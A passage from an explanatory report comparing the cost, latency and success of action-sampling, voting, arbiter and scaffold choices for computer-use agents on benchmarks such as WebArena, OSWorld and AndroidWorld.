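| Five candidates | 23.0 cents | 8.6 cents |
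| Five candidates and an arbiter | 27.6 cents | 13.2 cents |
| Ten candidates | 46.0 cents | 13.6 cents |

With caching, the arbiter costs more than the four extra candidates together. Its prompt starts with different instructions, so the provider has to process the page again. A developer could avoid some of this repeated processing by putting the page at the start of both prompts. Caching also increases the percentage saved by skipping the arbiter when the candidates agree. Skipping it on half of the steps saves 8% without caching and 17% with it.

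The discount depends on how the scaffold builds and sends its requests. If it sends all five at once, the provider may not have stored the prompt yet and may charge full price for each. Caching between steps is harder, because deleting an old page changes the prompt from that point on. Lee and colleagues report total tokens without prices or cache discounts, so their counts probably overstate how much more a developer would pay for extra candidates.

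### Waiting time

Parallel candidates take as long as the slowest one. If $t_i$ is the time for candidate $i$, $t_{\text{arb}}$ the time for the arbiter, $g$ the share of steps that use it and $t_{\text{web}}$ the time the website needs, the average step takes

$$T = \max_i t_i + g\,t_{\text{arb}} + t_{\text{web}}$$

The Berkeley study reports no times, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a typical reply takes five seconds, the slowest of five takes seven, the arbiter takes five and the page takes two. A ten-step task then takes 70 seconds with one candidate, 90 with a vote, 140 with an arbiter at every step and 115 with an arbiter at half of them. The deduplicator, which merges equivalent typed text, adds another sequential call on some steps.

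Selection can be fast. Bai and colleagues cite V-Droid, a phone agent that scores candidate actions with a verifier and takes 4.3 seconds per step, while typical phone agents take more than 20 seconds.

Splitting a task among several model roles also adds waiting time, because the roles often have to work one after another. Favreau and colleagues report that, on 90 phone tasks, Minitap took 281 seconds per task and a single agent took 137. Minitap succeeded almost twice as often, so the time per solved task was roughly the same for both. The single agent also lacked Minitap's other safeguards, so splitting doesn't account for the whole difference.

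### Tokens per solved task

Dividing the tokens per attempt by the success rate gives the tokens spent per task solved. The table shows this figure for the Berkeley results, using the best threshold for CATTS, which calls the arbiter only when the candidates disagree.

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web | GoBrowse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 250,000 | 750,000 | 54,000 |
| Vote of five | 1.1 million | 4.4 million | 280,000 |
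| Vote of ten | 2.1 million | 9.5 million | 550,000 |
| Five candidates and an arbiter | 1.0 million | 3.5 million | 260,000 |
| CATTS | 850,000 | 2.9 million | 410,000 |

Using a single candidate takes the least computation to solve a task on all three benchmarks, and every other method takes at least three times as much. Among the sampling methods, CATTS takes the least on the two harder benchmarks. It took more than the arbiter on GoBrowse because it used ten candidates there and the arbiter used five.

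These averages don't show how many tokens each additional success required. On WebArena-Lite, CATTS solved about 15 more of the 165 tasks than a single candidate did and used 309,000 more tokens per task, or about 3.4 million tokens for each additional task solved. That figure uses the gain from the best setting tested. With the average gain over all settings, it would be about five million. A vote of ten used about 19 million tokens for each additional task solved.

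The extra computation pays for itself if a failure costs the user more than

$$L^* = \frac{\text{extra cost per attempt}}{\text{gain in success rate}}$$

At GPT-5.6 Sol's input price and without caching, $L^*$ for CATTS is about $14 with the best threshold and $20 with the average gain. At Luna's price of $0.20 per million input tokens, it is between $0.70 and $1. These figures assume that both models would gain as much as the older open model in the Berkeley study, which nobody has tested. A wrong hotel booking easily costs more than $20. A failed price lookup usually costs much less, and if the user can see that it failed, running the agent again is cheaper than sampling five candidates at every step.

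### What splitting costs in dollars

Favreau and colleagues also varied which of Minitap's roles used an expensive model. The last column divides the cost by the success rate.

| Version | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model in every role | 78.9% | $1.26 | $1.60 |
| Small model in every role except the decider | 79.4% | $1.12 | $1.41 |
| Mixed budget models, decider unchanged | 79.4% | $1.32 | $1.66 |
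| Cheap decider as well | 10.0% | $0.32 | $3.20 |

The version that cost the least per attempt cost the most per solved task. Using a small model for the other roles saved only 11%, which suggests the decider accounts for most of the cost.

On short exercises with web widgets, splitting each task into subtasks cost $0.63 per task, compared with $0.38 without splitting. The agent also succeeded slightly less often when it split tasks, so the cost per solved task roughly doubled.

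### Describing what changed on the page

A better description of the page may help more than a vote. Oyamada and colleagues tested 39 ways of presenting pages and history to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, running each of 82 tasks from a checked version of WebArena three times. With the full accessibility tree and no information about changes to the page, the agent succeeded 40.6% of the time. This rose to 53.3% when the scaffold added a list of changes in plain language, such as a new "Submit" button with its number.

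Fixed rules generate these descriptions without an extra model call. The descriptions raised success by 12.7 points, while marking the changed elements in the page instead raised it by 7.3. The 12.7-point gain is about 2.8 standard errors if the runs are independent, but it may be somewhat inflated because it was the largest single improvement among many configurations. It is still far larger than the 1.3 points that voting and splitting together added to cotomi Act on the full WebArena benchmark, though that test used a different and probably stronger model.

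The same descriptions can replace old pages in the history. This cut the prompt from 23,900 to 6,300 tokens per step and changed the success rate by only 1.1 points. With this change, a scaffold could sample almost four candidates with the tokens it previously used for one. However, the gains from the two uses of the descriptions overlap. Together, they raised success by 13.8 points, while their separate gains add up to 22.1.

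Showing the agent only the visible part of the page and letting it ask for the rest cut the time per task from 471 to 184 seconds, with similar accuracy. This changes the user's wait by more than any of the selection methods would in the timing example above.

Changing the scaffold can also lower the cost of much longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, has 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. With Claude Opus 4.8, the benchmark's own scaffold completed 20.6% of them at about $72 per task. *StateAct* (2026) describes a scaffold that relies on program state before screenshots. With the same model, that scaffold completed 26.9% at about $7.80 per task, which reduced the cost per completed task from about $350 to $29.

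The gain of 6.3 points is only about seven tasks and could be due to chance, but the saving is too large to be due to chance. Part of the saving may come from other differences in settings, because the benchmark's run allowed 500 steps with maximum thinking, while *StateAct* used 200 turns and let the model decide how much to think.

Some scaffolds save computation by not calling the model at every step. Bai and colleagues cite ActionEngine, which turns frequent sequences of actions into programs. ActionEngine reduced the average number of model calls per task from 10.2 to 1.8 and the cost from $0.71 to $0.06. This approach suits routine jobs on familiar websites, where a vote would mostly confirm the same action.

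### More steps

A higher step limit uses no extra computation on tasks that the agent finishes early. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the corrected desktop benchmark, lists several models at three step limits.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
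| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

All four improved by 5 to 15 points when the limit rose from 15 to 50 steps. From 50 to 100 steps, two improved and two got slightly worse, but most of these changes are within the noise of a single run. When the limit cuts off unfinished tasks, it is therefore worth raising before paying for more candidates.

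The desktop agent GTA1 offers a rough comparison between sampling more proposals and allowing more steps. It did as well with one proposal per step and a 100-step limit as with eight proposals per step and a 50-step limit. The first setup needs at most 100 planning calls, while the second can need 400, plus a judge at every step.

Higher limits help less if the agent keeps working on subgoals it can't complete. Wang and colleagues included some impossible subgoals, for example ones that needed a menu option that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 took an average of 9.5 steps on each one it attempted, Claude Sonnet 5 took 39.8 and MiniMax M3 took 80.7. Even Opus 5 once went 59 steps without making progress.

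### More reasoning per step

Longer reasoning is cheap because most of the cost comes from input. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge recorded runs, raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum more than quadrupled the output but increased the cost for all 305 tasks by only 29%, from $193 to $250. The judge agreed with people on 94.1% of subgoals at maximum effort, up from 89.1% at low effort.

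More reasoning didn't always help. Luna's agreement fell from 88.5% at low effort to 84.0% at high effort, then rose to 91.2% at maximum effort. These figures are for judging finished runs, and more reasoning may affect the choice of the next click differently.

In the caching example, each extra candidate costs one cent, about the same as 500 more tokens of reasoning, so a developer could spend four cents on either four extra candidates or 2,000 more tokens. No published study seems to have compared these options on web tasks. The candidates can run in parallel, while longer reasoning makes the user wait.

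The closest evidence from web agents is that Gan and colleagues' small agent completed eight more tasks when it used two extra calls after every action. They did not test a vote with the same number of calls.

### A different model

Choosing another model can make a larger difference than any selection method, sometimes at a lower price. The table gives some results from Wang and colleagues. A task counts as complete if a model judge finds that the agent completed every feasible subgoal.

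| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | $5.60 | $7.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | $2.47 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | $9.56 | $12.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | $0.51 | $0.69 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, 125 billion parameters | 55.1% | $0.20 | $0.36 |
| Qwen 3.5, 122 billion parameters | 16.7% | $0.68 | $4.07 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion parameters | 32.1% | $0.15 | $0.47 |
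| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion parameters | 10.2% | $0.16 | $1.57 |

The first four models score within about one standard error of each other, but their prices differ by a factor of almost 19. A developer who switches from Sol to Luna could sample many candidates at every step and still pay less.

The newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed three times as many tasks as the older one for about the same price. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next's completion rate was 38 percentage points higher than Qwen 3.5's, and it cost less than a third as much. In the Berkeley study, CATTS raised Qwen 3.5's success rate on WebArena-Lite by about six percentage points and used five times as many tokens. The benchmarks differ, so these gains aren't directly comparable, but a developer who still runs the older model should probably replace it before adding voting.

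Newer models can also be faster. OpenAI reports that, in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they are much higher than the completion rates reported for *StateAct*.

### Do the best current scores use sampling?

On the corrected OSWorld benchmark, agents that make one attempt per task now score higher than those that choose among several. In December 2025, Agent S3 reached 72.6% by choosing among ten attempts per task. By August 2026, according to Yutori, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 83.4% with one attempt per task. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a scaffold that can also write code, had the highest score, 90.2%, again with one attempt.

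The official results have a column for methods that run several attempts, but it doesn't show whether a method samples several actions at each step. They list GTA1 as a single-attempt method, although it compares several proposals before each action. Some of the other scaffolds could therefore also sample actions without the results showing it.

OSWorld 2.0 leaves more room for improvement. When it came out in June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% but used less than a fifth as many tokens, so it needed less than a third as many per completed task. Steel.dev's results page lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% completion and 77.9% partial credit. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

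On WebArena, cotomi Act's 75.7% from May 2026 does include voting and splitting, though they contributed little to it.

### Do the gains survive as models improve?

A strong agent has fewer failures to correct, so the same method will usually add fewer percentage points to its success rate. The share of failures the method removes is more informative. Three earlier studies tested one method on both weak and strong agents.

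| Method | Weaker agent | Failures removed | Stronger agent | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten whole attempts, desktop | GPT-5 Mini, 49.8% to 60.2% | 21% | GPT-5, 62.6% to 69.9% | 20% |
| Eight commands per step, terminal | Qwen3.6-35B, 47.5% to 55.2% | 15% | K2-Horizon, 73.3% to 76.7% | 13% |
| Trained selector at each step, phone | Qwen3-VL-8B, 27.7% to 40.2% | 17% | GPT-5.6, 54.5% to 61.6% | 16% |

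In each pair, the method removed about the same share of failures from both agents. For the three other agents in the phone study, it removed between 8% and 11% of failures, with no clear relation to the agents' strength. Selection therefore seems to keep working as agents improve, at least up to GPT-5.6. No published test of step-level selection appears to cover GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models. None of these three studies used full websites.

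However, the best selection method may depend on the size of the agent's model, since the critic Bel lost almost all its advantage over region voting when that model was much larger.

As agents improve, each additional success takes more tokens, even if a method keeps removing the same share of failures. On WebArena-Lite, CATTS removed 15% of failures and used 309,000 more tokens per task. At those rates, an agent that succeeds 39% of the time would use about 3.4 million extra tokens for each additional solved task, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would use about 21 million. Lower token prices could offset this increase, and so could a move to tasks where failures are more expensive.

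The possible gain from choosing between attempts can also shrink as the agent improves. Favreau and colleagues later made Minitap more reliable without changing its models by adding stricter checks against what is on the device, tools that read a whole list, and rules for counting and dates. The initial version solved 83.2% of AndroidWorld tasks on average and 90.5% in at least one of two runs, so a perfect choice between two attempts would have gained 7.3 points. The final version solved 98.0% on average and every task in at least one of three runs, so a perfect choice among three would gain only two points. They developed the changes on other versions of the same tasks, so the possible gain would probably be larger on an unfamiliar app. On web exercises they had not used during development, the changes raised success by 7.1 points.

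On longer tasks, a vote may not be able to correct the remaining failures. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents carry out single actions well but forget constraints, miss messages that arrive during the task and skip the final check. They use less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors. If an agent has forgotten that a receipt must be from March, five samples may all propose attaching the one from April. A majority vote would then select the wrong receipt, though a selector that rereads the user's request could catch the error.
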